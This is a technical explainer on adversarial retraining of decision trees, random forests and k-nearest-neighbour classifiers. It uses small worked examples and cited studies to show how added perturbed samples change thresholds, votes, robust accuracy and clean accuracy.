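# Adversarial retraining of random forests, decision trees and k-nearest-neighbour models: robustness gains and clean-accuracy costs

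## The three classifiers, the retraining procedure and how results are measured

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a class, such as fraudulent or legitimate, to new cases. An adversarial example is a case that somebody has slightly altered to make the classifier get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks and images, but much practical data comes in tables, for which people often use simpler models. Decision trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests, random forests take a vote among many trees, and k-nearest-neighbour classifiers (k-NN) compare a new case with stored ones. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) note in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that trees and forests remain prominent in health care and finance.

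High accuracy does not make these models robust. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then computed the smallest change to an image that would flip each model's classification. Their random forest misclassified only 0.20% of the test images, yet the tree ensembles were the least robust under every distance measure they tried.

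Adversarial retraining means attacking the model, adding the altered samples to the training data under their correct labels, and fitting the model again. It is a standard defence for neural networks. Researchers disagree about how much it helps decision trees, random forests and k-NN, partly because they test the retrained models in different ways.

### How the three models classify

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the sample left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class. Blockeel, Devos and colleagues (2023), in *Decision trees*, describe the usual way to grow a tree, called recursive partitioning. The algorithm picks the most informative test, divides the data by its outcome, and repeats this on each part until a part contains a single class or is too small to be worth dividing. Some algorithms grow the full tree and then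 prune it.

"Informative" needs a number, and the common choice is the Gini impurity. For a node with N₀ samples of class 0 and N₁ of class 1, Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, write it as

G(N₀, N₁) = 1 − (N₀ / (N₀ + N₁))² − (N₁ / (N₀ + N₁))²

A node with only one class has impurity 0, and an even mixture has 0.5. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, give the equivalent form 2p₀p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the class shares. This is the expected error rate from labelling a sample in the node at random, in proportion to those shares. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of samples on each, and the algorithm chooses the split with the lowest score. To break ties, it places the threshold midway between two neighbouring data points.

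Seven samples with a single feature show the rule at work. Class 0 sits at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and class 1 at 0.35, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Before any split the impurity is 1 − (3/7)² − (4/7)², or about 0.490. There are six places to cut:

| Threshold | Left side (class 0, class 1) | Right side (class 0, class 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1, 0 | 2, 4 | 0.381 |
| 0.25 | 2, 0 | 1, 4 | 0.229 |
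| 0.325 | 3, 0 | 0, 4 | 0 |
| 0.525 | 3, 1 | 0, 3 | 0.214 |
| 0.75 | 3, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.343 |
| 0.85 | 3, 3 | 0, 1 | 0.429 |

The tree splits at 0.325 and stops because both sides are pure. The score depends only on counts, so it does not reflect that the gap around 0.325 is 0.05 wide while the gap around 0.525 is 0.35 wide. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, identify this neglect of distance as a source of fragile trees. It is why a perfect split can be a poor one under attack.

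A random forest grows many such trees and makes them differ in two ways, which *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original data and drawn from it at random with replacement, so some data points appear more than once and others not at all. At each node, the algorithm searches only a random subset of the features for the best split. For classification, Biau and Scornet give the usual subset size as the square root of the number of features, with trees grown until their leaves are as small as a single data point. The R package they describe grows 500 trees by default. In the original algorithm, each tree casts one vote and the majority wins. The *Ensemble methods* page of the Python library scikit-learn describes a variant that averages the trees' class probabilities instead.

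k-NN builds no model at all. As scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* page puts it, the method "simply stores instances of the training data". To classify a new case, it finds the k stored samples nearest to it and returns the most common class among them. With k = 1 the answer is the class of the single nearest sample. Because everything rests on distance, the scaling of the features matters much more for k-NN than for a tree, which only ever compares one feature with one threshold.

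### Attacking models that have no gradient

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not work on trees, because they are discrete and non-differentiable. A tree returns the same answer throughout a box of feature space, and k-NN does so throughout a cell around its stored points, so the gradient is zero inside each region and the answer changes abruptly at the edge.

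One way round this is to search the regions themselves. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) introduced a simple search for single trees. It starts from the leaf where a sample lands, looks through neighbouring leaves for one with a different class, and changes the features on the path between them. This is quick but does not guarantee the smallest change. Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to find the smallest change that flips the prediction of an ensemble of trees. They translate the ensemble into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every threshold test and another variable for every leaf. Constraints keep the variables consistent, and a solver minimises the distance from the original sample. They also proved that even finding an input to which an ensemble gives a chosen answer is NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely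 to cover every case. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), the exact attack can take up to an hour per sample on a large model, which makes it too slow for retraining on thousands of samples.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a region-based attack that works on all three models and uses it to benchmark defences. The attack treats the classifier as a set of convex regions, each with one label. For each region whose label differs from the sample's, it solves a small convex optimisation problem to find the nearest point, then keeps the nearest of all these points, which gives the smallest possible change. A tree with 8 leaves has only 8 regions, but a forest of ten such trees can have as many as 8¹⁰, over a billion, and a 3-NN classifier with 1,000 stored samples can have about 166 million.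 For forests and for k above 1, the paper therefore uses an approximate version that searches only regions containing a nearby training sample of another class, 50 regions for 3-NN and 100 for forests. This version still returns a real adversarial example, but perhaps not the closest one, so it can make a model look more robust than it is.

An attacker who cannot see inside the model can still query it. Some query attacks need only the predicted label, such as one by Chen and colleagues that picks a direction and uses binary search to find how far along it the label changes. Although the label changes abruptly, this distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so an optimiser can minimise it. Other attacks use the model's scores. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes within the allowed range and keeps those that raise the error. A third family estimates a gradient from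 tiny test steps, which can fail without warning on trees.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compared attacks on random forests and XGBoost, a tree ensemble that adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. It averaged each model's accuracy over a range of attack sizes. On phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.980 under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients, and 0.362 under Square Attack. The forest scored 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack on the same data, and 0.806 and 0.184 on a network-intrusion set. The two attacks used different numbers of queries, but that does not explain the gap on XGBoost, since raising ZOO from 20 steps to 200 on the phishing data did not change its result. ZOO estimates gradients from tiny steps, and a step that stays inside a leaf does not change the model's output, however many steps the attacker takes.

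The remaining way to attack these models is to craft adversarial samples on a substitute model and transfer them to the target. Papernot and colleagues sent chosen inputs to a target model, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, attacked the substitute with ordinary gradient methods, and tried the resulting samples on the target. On handwritten digits, neural-network substitutes reproduced up to 85.67% of a k-NN model's labels but at most 62.75% of a decision tree's. The decision tree was still the most vulnerable of the models they tested when they transferred samples between models, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the samples, depending on which model they came from. k-NN was less vulnerable. A substitute for k-NN can also be a smoothed version of the neighbour vote, which has a gradient.

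### Retraining, step by step

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make to a sample, usually applied to each feature separately. Without this limit, an attack could turn any sample into any other. Once ε is fixed, retraining runs as follows.

1. Fit the model on the original training set.
2. For each training sample x with label y, or for a chosen share of them, run an attack that looks for a perturbed sample x′ within ε of x that the model labels as something other than y.
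3. Add each x′ to the training set with the label y, and keep the original samples.
4. Fit a new model of the same type on the enlarged set. For k-NN, fitting just means storing the extra samples.
5. Measure the new model on unperturbed test samples and on attacked ones.
6. If wanted, go back to step 2 and attack the new model.

Retraining procedures vary considerably. Yang and colleagues attack each training sample once, add the perturbed samples that lie within 0.3 of the originals, and refit once. Rajhans and Khawarev add perturbed samples equal in number to 25% of the training set. Kantchelian and colleagues, who worked with boosted trees, generated new perturbed samples before each of 1,000 rounds of tree-building. They generated more than 11 million in all but never trained on more than 24,000 at a time. Retraining made their model much harder to fool by altering a few pixels, but easier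 to fool under every other measure of distance. Retraining can therefore make a model more robust to one kind of change and less robust to another, even when clean accuracy does not fall.

Step 3 assumes that a small change doesn't alter a sample's true class. If samples of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their perturbed copies can land on the same point with different labels, and the new model then has to fit contradictory data. The class separation, which is the smallest distance between samples of different classes, is therefore worth knowing before choosing a budget. In the seven-point set, the separation is 0.05.

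Budgets are also hard to compare between studies because their scales differ. Yang and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.3 is nearly a third of a feature's range. The 0.3 that Rajhans and Khawarev use is 0.3 standard deviations. Gerlach and colleagues criticise researchers for picking budgets arbitrarily, and they propose raising ε until the attack fools an ordinary forest on a tenth of the samples it would otherwise classify correctly. They also leave directed retraining out of their comparison. They consider it redundant for trees because robust splitting, which scores each split under the worst allowed perturbation, already takes the attacked samples into account.

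### Measuring the gain and the cost

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test samples that a model classifies correctly. Clean cost is clean accuracy before retraining minus clean accuracy after it, so a negative cost means that retraining also improved accuracy on unperturbed samples. Gerlach and colleagues report that robustly trained models typically lose some accuracy.

The robustness radius of a sample is its distance to the nearest point that the model labels differently. Robust accuracy is the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Gerlach and colleagues define their version, adversarial accuracy, as the share of samples whose predicted label no allowed change can alter, even if that label is wrong. By that definition, a model that puts everything in class 1 scores 100%, whereas its robust accuracy on the seven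 points would be 4/7.

This example uses ε = 0.10 and the same seven points for training and testing. The tree that splits at 0.325 has a clean accuracy of 7/7. Its robustness radii are 0.225, 0.125 and 0.025 for the class 0 samples, and 0.025, 0.375, 0.475 and 0.575 for the class 1 samples. An attacker can push only the points at 0.30 and 0.35 across the threshold, so robust accuracy is 5/7. No classifier can have a robust accuracy above 6/7 on this set, because the attacker can move both of those points to 0.325, where any prediction is wrong for one of them.

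A 1-NN classifier also switches class at 0.325, halfway between 0.30 and 0.35, so it has the same clean and robust accuracy as the decision tree. The trees in a random forest disagree because a bootstrap sample of seven omits any given point about 34% of the time. If a tree's sample omits 0.35 but includes 0.30 and 0.70, the tree splits at 0.50. But most samples include 0.35, and most include 0.30, so the vote of a large forest still flips at 0.325. A 3-NN classifier switches at 0.45, so it misclassifies the sample at 0.35 but classifies the other six correctly even under attack. Its robust accuracy is therefore 6/7 without any retraining, but its clean accuracy is also only 6/7.

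Published studies often report other summaries. Yang and colleagues average the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attack finds, over 100 correctly classified test samples, and divide the average after a defence by the average before it. A ratio above 1 means a more robust model. The average can be high even when some samples are easy to attack. The seven-point tree has a mean radius of 0.26, more than twice the budget, but the attacker still fools it on two of the seven samples. Rajhans and Khawarev average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a maximum, so their score combines clean accuracy with accuracy under attack.

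The choice of perturbed samples matters more than the choice of summary. In a replayed attack, the tester takes samples made the same way as those in the retraining set, usually by attacking the original model, and counts how many the retrained model classifies correctly. In a fresh attack, the tester runs the attack again on the retrained model itself. The two can give very different results because retraining moves the model's boundaries, and the old perturbed samples were aimed at the old boundaries. A 1-NN model that has stored a perturbed sample under its correct label will always classify that exact sample correctly, and a replayed attack will count this as a success even if the model still misclassifies a slightly different perturbation. Robust accuracy, by definition, requires a strong fresh attack. As the ZOO results show, a fresh attack that is unsuited to trees may find no adversarial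 samples even when many exist.

Before retraining, the tree, the forest and the 1-NN classifier each classify 7 of 7 samples correctly on clean data and 5 of 7 under attack, and retraining could at best recover one more. The results need to show which model gains most from retraining, how much clean accuracy it loses in exchange, and whether the gain holds against fresh attacks or only replayed ones.

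## How perturbed samples move tree thresholds and forest votes

A tree compares one feature with one threshold at a time, so a perturbation changes its prediction only if it moves a feature across a threshold. In the seven-point tree, which splits at 0.325, shifting the sample at 0.90 by 0.50, down to 0.40, doesn't change its predicted class, but shifting the sample at 0.30 by only 0.03, up to 0.33, causes an error.

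### Why only crossings matter

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, use this to describe any tree ensemble. They collect every threshold in the model and replace each sample with a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each threshold. Samples with the same list lie in the same region and always get the same output. A feature with m thresholds has m + 1 intervals, and the number of regions is the product of these interval counts over all features. Their small example has two trees and two features with two thresholds each, giving nine regions. Crossing a single threshold in this example can change the output from −15 to 70. The ensembles they trained, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, had between 18 and 4,597 thresholds.

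Whether an attacker can flip an answer depends on how close the sample is to the threshold, which the list of answers does not record. Chen and colleagues point out that a sample can cross a threshold only if it lies within ε of it on the feature being tested. Changes to other features do not affect that split. In a fraud detector, a small change in a transaction's value might therefore flip many predictions while a large change in its time flips none.

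Tiny changes to the input can alter a forest's predictions. On a payment-fraud data set, Gerlach and colleagues trained a forest that classified 77% of samples correctly, but only 10% of its predictions held up against changes of at most 0.00015 per feature. They had chosen that limit to fool a different forest, tuned on the same data, on about a tenth of samples. Evidently, two forests trained on the same data can differ greatly in how many samples lie close to their thresholds. On the Adult income data, accuracy was 85%, and 84% of predictions held up against changes of at most 0.0033 per feature.

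Moving every threshold has the same effect as moving every sample the other way. *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) studies trees stored in analogue memory chips, where each threshold drifts slightly. This drift hurt ordinary trees, but trees with soft thresholds, which send a sample near the threshold partly down both branches, lost only 0.6% of their accuracy. They also withstood an attack on the root node better. Part of the fragility therefore comes from the hard cutoff at each threshold, which adding samples does not change.

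### A tree with one split

Retraining can still move a threshold to a safer place. With ε = 0.10, the attacker can push the class 0 sample at 0.30 up to 0.40 and the class 1 sample at 0.35 down to 0.25. Adding these two perturbed samples with their true labels gives nine samples, whose classes from left to right are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The impurity before any split is 1 − (4/9)² − (5/9)², or about 0.494. There are now eight places to cut:

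| Threshold | Left side (class 0, class 1) | Right side (class 0, class 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1, 0 | 3, 5 | 0.417 |
| 0.225 | 2, 0 | 2, 5 | 0.317 |
| 0.275 | 2, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.444 |
| 0.325 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 | 0.344 |
| 0.375 | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | 0.433 |
| 0.55 | 4, 2 | 0, 3 | 0.296 |
| 0.75 | 4, 3 | 0, 2 | 0.381 |
| 0.85 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 | 0.444 |

At the old threshold of 0.325, the left side has impurity 0.375 and the right side 0.32, so the score is (4 × 0.375 + 5 × 0.32) / 9 = 0.344. At 0.55, the left side has impurity 0.444 and the right side is pure, so the score is (6 × 0.444) / 9 = 0.296. This is the lowest score in the table, so a tree with one split moves its threshold to 0.55.

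The new tree misclassifies the sample at 0.35, so clean accuracy falls from 7/7 to 6/7. All the other samples are now at least 0.15 from the threshold, out of the attacker's reach, so robust accuracy rises from 5/7 to 6/7, the highest possible for these points.

This result depends on the attack using its whole budget. An attack that looks for the smallest change, such as the exact one by Kantchelian and colleagues, stops just past the threshold, with a margin of 0.0001 in their implementation. On the seven points, it would produce samples at about 0.3251 and 0.3249. Retraining on those moves the one-split tree's threshold only to about 0.338. The samples at 0.30 and 0.35 are still within the attack budget of the new threshold, so robust accuracy stays at 5/7.

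The number of perturbed samples matters too. Suppose that only class 1 attacks, as in fraud detection, where honest customers have no reason to disguise themselves. Retraining then adds only the class 1 sample at 0.25. The threshold 0.325 scores 0.188 and the next best, 0.225, scores 0.208, so the tree doesn't change. If the same sample is added twice, the scores become 0.267 and 0.190, and the threshold moves to 0.225. No class 1 sample can now cross it, but the tree misclassifies the honest sample at 0.30. Splits depend on sample counts, so a few perturbed samples may have no effect, while a few more may move the threshold a long way.

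### What happens when the tree keeps growing

A tree without a depth limit also makes its first cut at 0.55, but the left side of that cut still holds four samples of class 0 and two of class 1. The next cut, at 0.225, scores 0.333 within that node. The algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, which gives cuts at 0.225, 0.275, 0.325, 0.375 and 0.55. The finished tree predicts 0 below 0.225, then 1, 0, 1 and 0 in the next four intervals, and 1 above 0.55.

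This tree classifies all seven original samples and both perturbed samples correctly, so it scores 7/7 on the replayed attack. A fresh attack can cause errors on three samples. The sample at 0.20, which was safe before retraining, can now move to 0.25, where the tree predicts class 1. The samples at 0.30 and 0.35 each need to move only slightly more than 0.025. Robust accuracy is therefore 4/7, lower than before retraining.

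Stopping partway does not help either. At a depth of three, the tree has the cuts at 0.55 and 0.225 and one more at 0.275 or 0.375, which tie. Its results are the same whichever it takes:

| Tree | Clean accuracy | Replayed attack | Robust accuracy (fresh attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 7/7 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| Retrained, one split | 6/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| Retrained, depth 3 | 6/7 | 7/7 | 4/7 |
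| Retrained, fully grown | 7/7 | 7/7 | 4/7 |

Depth determines whether a tree moves a threshold to fit the added samples or memorises them. A tree with one split has only one threshold, which must be a compromise between the original and perturbed samples. A deep tree can give each perturbed sample its own narrow band, and each band adds two thresholds that an attacker can cross.

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such bands glitches. A glitch occurs where the output jumps and then jumps back as one feature increases. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. In the fully grown tree, three of the bands are 0.05 wide and the output jumps by 1 at each edge, so their magnitude approaches 20. The original tree has only one threshold, so it has no glitches. Retraining isn't the only cause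 of glitches, which Chandra and colleagues found in almost every tree ensemble they examined. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell sharply and rose again over a tiny range of one cell measurement. Three oncologists independently judged this to be an error.

Buijs (2020), in *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, identifies three things that affect a tree's robustness: how often it uses each feature, how far its malicious leaves are from the nearest region it labels benign, and how many malicious samples fall in the benign regions. If class 1 is malicious, retraining the one-split tree increases the distance between the benign region and the nearest correctly classified malicious sample from 0.025 to 0.15, but the benign region now contains two malicious samples, one original and one perturbed. The fully grown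 tree has pure regions, but the distance is back to 0.025 and the tree tests its only feature five times.

### Evidence on depth

Kantchelian and colleagues faced this choice when they retrained boosted trees on handwritten digits. They had to raise the maximum depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate on the enlarged data. The deeper model became easier to fool under most measures of distance, which fits the pattern in the seven-point example. Depth may not be the cause, though, because the model also trained on samples from only one kind of attack.

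Gerlach and colleagues tested depth more directly, though without retraining. They trained ordinary forests with maximum depths from 3 to 9 and found the perturbation budget needed to fool each one on a tenth of samples. On three of the four data sets they plot, smaller changes were enough to fool deeper forests. On the fourth, a small set of radar signals called Ionosphere, they found no clear relation. They attribute this to small trees already learning enough from so little data, so that further splits add nothing.

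They also trained forests on data with random noise added, which resembles adversarial retraining without a directed attack. On Ionosphere, accuracy stayed at 92%, and the share of predictions that held up under attack rose from 83% to 88%. On a German credit data set, accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, but the share that held up fell from 70% to 50%. Like the fully grown tree above, the credit forest gained no robustness from extra samples that it could fit. Random noise seldom matches the changes an attacker would choose, so these results are only indirect evidence about adversarial retraining.

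Limiting the number of splits seems to help. Naik and colleagues trained XGBoost models on the Adult data with increasing penalties on extra splits, then counted the regions in which changing one chosen feature shifts the output by a set amount. The count fell as the penalty rose, while predictive performance hardly changed. The count doesn't reflect how wide the regions are or how many samples they hold, so having fewer sensitive regions doesn't necessarily mean higher robust accuracy.

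Shallow trees can still be very fragile. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examined Rashomon sets, collections of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one, using trees with a maximum depth of 4. When the researchers attacked each tree separately on three credit and criminal-justice data sets, accuracy fell by at least 60% for every tree but one. They had converted the features to yes-or-no values, so no threshold could move to a safer position. Such a tree can become more robust only by testing different features.

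### When the tree can switch features

Retraining can cause such a switch. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points and two features. A split on one feature is right for 80% of the points, but an attacker can push every point across it, so its worst-case accuracy is 0. A split on the other feature is right for 70% of the points whatever the attacker does. Ordinary training picks the fragile feature because it scores better on the original points.

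Adding perturbed samples changes the Gini impurity of a split. Take ten samples, five of each class, and three features called A, B and C. Feature A is 0.45 for every class 0 sample and 0.55 for every class 1 sample. Features B and C each put one sample of each class on the wrong side of the threshold, and the four misplaced samples are all different. No sample is within the perturbation limit, ε = 0.10, of the thresholds on B or C. A one-split tree chooses A because its impurity is 0, compared with 0.32 for B and C. The tree's clean accuracy is 10/10, but its robust accuracy is 0/10 because an attacker can swap the two values of A.

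The attack adds ten perturbed samples with A swapped and B and C unchanged. Each value of A now occurs equally often in both classes, so A scores 0.5. B and C still score 0.32, and the retrained tree uses one of them. Clean accuracy falls to 8/10 and robust accuracy rises to 8/10. Retraining works here because the data contain a second feature that is less accurate but far harder to attack.

### Votes in a forest

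A forest combines its trees' predictions by voting. Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2015), in *Small margin ensembles can be robust to class-label noise*, define the vote margin of a sample as the share of votes for its correct class minus the share for the most popular other class. With two classes, an attacker must change the votes of a share of trees greater than half the margin. If 60% of trees vote for the right class and 40% for the other, the margin is 0.2, and the attacker must change the votes of more than 10% of the trees.

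On the seven-point example, the forest has the same clean accuracy (7/7) and robust accuracy (4/7) as the single fully grown tree. A bootstrap sample of nine contains any given sample with probability 1 − (8/9)⁹, or about 65%. For large data sets the figure is about 63%, since *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) puts the share of missing samples at 37%. With a single feature, a fully grown tree cuts midway between neighbouring samples of different classes, so at any point it predicts the class of the nearest sample in its own resample. At least 65% of the trees therefore vote for the class of the nearest of all nine samples, which is also the single tree's prediction. Retraining does reduce the forest's vote margins, for example from 0.50 to 0.36 at 0.30.

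Hall and Samworth (2005), in *Properties of bagged nearest neighbour classifiers*, proved a related result. For large datasets, averaging nearest-neighbour classifiers over resamples drawn with replacement improves them only if each resample is smaller than 69% of the data. At that fraction, ln 2, a given training point has an even chance of being included. Above it, the point appears in most resamples, so it still determines the predictions closest to it.

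If each tree trains on a smaller resample, the forest can outvote the perturbed samples. Sabzevari and colleagues explain that a sample surrounded by another class usually loses the vote if it appears in fewer than half of the resamples, though this cutoff is only approximate. If each tree trains on five draws from the nine samples, the perturbed sample at 0.25 appears in 45% of resamples, but its class still gets 53% of the vote at that position because some trees without it predict class 1 from the sample at 0.35. With three draws, its class gets only 46%, and the forest predicts class 0 throughout that stretch. Its clean and robust accuracy are then both 6/7, as with the one-split tree.

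Sabzevari and colleagues found that, on data with wrong labels, smaller resamples consistently improved plain bagged trees. In random forests the effect varied between problems, and full-size resamples gave the best overall accuracy. A perturbed sample is correctly labelled but, like a mislabelled one, is isolated among samples of the other class. Smaller resamples reduce its influence, but also that of genuine rare cases.

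With several features, the trees differ in more useful ways. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes a random forest as a nearest-neighbour method that learns which samples count as close. A training sample influences a new case through the trees in which the two share a leaf. About 63% of the trees train on any given perturbed sample and, if fully grown, they vote for its label at its exact position, unless an identical sample has a different label. Slightly further away, fewer trees vote for that label because leaf boundaries differ between trees. A retrained forest can thus classify all the perturbed samples in its training set correctly without protecting much of the space around them.

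Random feature subsets also make a forest less dependent on any one feature before retraining. In a large forest of one-split trees, each offered one of the earlier features A, B and C at random, a third of the trees use each feature. Six of the ten samples have a margin of 1 because all three features classify them correctly, and the other four have a margin of 1/3. Swapping the value of A changes a third of the votes and lowers each margin by 2/3, so the first six samples are still classified correctly and the other four are not. Clean accuracy is 10/10 and robust accuracy is 6/10.

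When this forest is retrained, the attack can produce only four perturbed samples. These are too few to change the majority in any leaf, whichever feature the tree uses, so the votes do not change.

| Model | Clean before | Robust before | Clean after | Robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-split tree | 10/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Forest of one-split trees | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 |

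Retraining changes neither the forest's robustness nor its clean accuracy. The forest has less to gain than the tree because the attack finds fewer samples to add, and because a third of its trees must use A however badly A scores. The retrained tree can stop using A, so it ends up more robust than the forest but less accurate on clean data. Yang and colleagues attacked retrained trees and forests to measure how far real forests follow this pattern.

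Gerlach and colleagues varied the number of trees in a forest from 5 to 125 and found little or no effect on robustness once there were enough trees. Adding trees gives a more precise estimate of the same vote shares, which depend on the features, the resamples and the depth of the trees.

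## How perturbed samples change nearest-neighbour regions

Fitting a k-NN model means storing the training data rather than learning thresholds, so retraining adds samples and leaves the old ones unchanged. Each stored sample has a Voronoi cell, the region of feature space closer to it than to any other stored sample. A 1-NN model gives every point in the cell that sample's label. The cell of an added sample covers space that belonged to neighbouring cells, and the prediction changes wherever those cells had the other class's label.

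### One neighbour

In the seven-point example, the class 1 sample at 0.35 has a cell that runs from 0.325 to 0.525. Retraining with ε = 0.10 adds a class 0 sample at 0.40 and a class 1 sample at 0.25. The sample at 0.40 narrows the 0.35 sample's cell to 0.05, a quarter of its former width. The sample at 0.25 takes a strip 0.05 wide, half from the class 0 sample at 0.20 and half from the one at 0.30. The retrained model has the same boundaries as the fully grown tree, so its robust accuracy also falls from 5/7 to 4/7. The mean robustness radius falls from 0.26 to 0.14. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, retraining likewise left 1-NN less robust on eight of nine data sets.

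With several features, the two models would differ because the edges of Voronoi cells can slant in any direction, while the edges of a tree's boxes are always parallel to the feature axes.

Moving a point changes its distance to any stored sample by at most the distance moved. Hagai and Weiss (2024) use this in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* to show that if the nearest sample of another class is more than δ farther away than the nearest sample of the right class, no change smaller than δ/2 can flip the prediction. A stored sample is at distance 0 from itself, so no change smaller than half its distance to the nearest sample of another class can flip its prediction.

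Adding samples can shorten that distance but never lengthen it. For the sample at 0.20, the nearest class 1 sample is 0.15 away before retraining and 0.05 away afterwards, so the guarantee falls from 0.075 to 0.025. The true radius can be larger than the guarantee, because other samples of the same class may extend the safe region. This sample's true radius was 0.125 before retraining, because of its neighbour at 0.30, and is 0.025 afterwards, equal to the guarantee.

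### Three or five neighbours

With a larger k, the other neighbours can outvote a stray sample. Before retraining, 3-NN misclassifies the sample at 0.35 but classifies the other six correctly.

Adding the same two perturbed samples undoes this. The class 0 sample at 0.30 is now between class 1 samples at 0.25 and 0.35, which outvote it. The class 1 sample at 0.35 is between class 0 samples at 0.30 and 0.40.

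| Model | Changes class at | Clean accuracy | Replayed attack | Robust accuracy (fresh attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN before | 0.325 | 7/7 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| 1-NN retrained | 0.225, 0.275, 0.325, 0.375, 0.55 | 7/7 | 7/7 | 4/7 |
| 3-NN before | 0.45 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| 3-NN retrained | 0.275, 0.325, 0.50 | 5/7 | 6/7 | 4/7 |
| 5-NN retrained | 0.45 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |

The two added samples came from an attack on 1-NN. An attack on the 3-NN model itself cannot fool it on any of the six samples it classifies correctly, which leaves only the sample at 0.35, which it already misclassifies. Adding only a perturbed copy of that sample, at 0.25, moves the boundary to 0.275. Clean accuracy stays at 6/7, because the model now classifies the sample at 0.35 correctly but misclassifies the one at 0.30. Robust accuracy still drops to 4/7.

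With five neighbours, the original samples outvote the added ones, so retraining gives the same boundary and the same scores as 5-NN without retraining. Retraining also adds samples near the boundary, so a k that was large enough before may be too small afterwards, and anyone who retrains a k-NN model should choose k again.

### Scale and density

k-NN adds up differences across all features, so the units of each feature decide how much it counts. Suppose a fraud detector stores two transactions. One is legitimate, for 100 euros from an account that is 5 years old, and the other is fraudulent, for 130 euros from an account that is 1 year old. A new transaction is for 110 euros from an account that is 1.5 years old.

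In raw units, the transaction in question is at a Euclidean distance of 10.6 from the legitimate transaction and 20.0 from the fraudulent one, so 1-NN classifies it as legitimate. Dividing amounts by 1,000 euros and ages by 10 years makes both features run from about 0 to 1. The distances become 0.350 and 0.054, and 1-NN classifies the same transaction as fraudulent.

| Model | Prediction | Change in amount that flips it | Change in age that flips it |
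|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, raw units | legitimate | 4.80 euros more | none possible |
| 1-NN, rescaled | fraudulent | none possible | 1.50 years more |
| Tree that splits on amount, either scale | legitimate | 5 euros more | none |
| Tree that splits on age, either scale | fraudulent | none | 1.50 years more |

A tree fitted to these two transactions can separate them perfectly by splitting on either amount at 115 euros or age at 3 years. Rescaling changes the thresholds to 0.115 and 0.3 but leaves every transaction on the same side of each split. The 1-NN model behaves almost like a tree whose split feature depends on the units of measurement.

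Feature scaling also affects how large a change the attacker needs. A budget of 0.05 on each rescaled feature allows changes of up to 50 euros and half a year. That is ten times what the attacker needs against the raw-unit model, but too little against the rescaled one, even if the attacker changes both features at once.

*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves that a point's k nearest neighbours stay the same as long as 2κ times the size of the shift is less than the gap between the distances to the kth and (k+1)th neighbours. The constant κ accounts for scale by limiting how fast distances can change as the point moves. It is 1 for ordinary unscaled distance. Stretching a feature tenfold makes distances respond ten times as strongly to that feature.

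If every feature is a yes-or-no value and distance means the largest difference in any one feature, any two different samples are exactly 1 apart, so the distances provide no useful scale. Yang and colleagues avoid this by converting such features into continuous ones with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a smaller number of combinations of them.

Cells are also smaller where samples crowd together. In the original 1-NN model, the sample at 0.70 can move by 0.375 before its label changes, but the one at 0.30 can move by only 0.025. Retraining adds samples in the crowded part, which makes the model more sensitive to ordinary input changes, even without an attacker. If every test sample drifts upwards by 0.03, the original model makes one error, on the sample that moves from 0.30 to 0.33, and the retrained model makes three.

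### Class separation and the r-optimal classifier

The constraint that limits robust accuracy to 6/7 on the seven points applies to any two samples of different classes that are less than 2ε apart. The point midway between them is within ε of both and can have only one label, so no classifier can be robust on both samples.

If the model and the attacker measure distance in the same way, the attack fails on any 1-NN training sample that is more than 2ε from every sample of another class, because the guarantee above then exceeds ε. Retraining therefore adds perturbed copies only of samples that have an opposite sample within 2ε, and no classifier can protect both samples in such a pair. A model could still gain by protecting only one sample of each pair, as the retrained one-split tree did, but a 1-NN model does not do this because it stores both.

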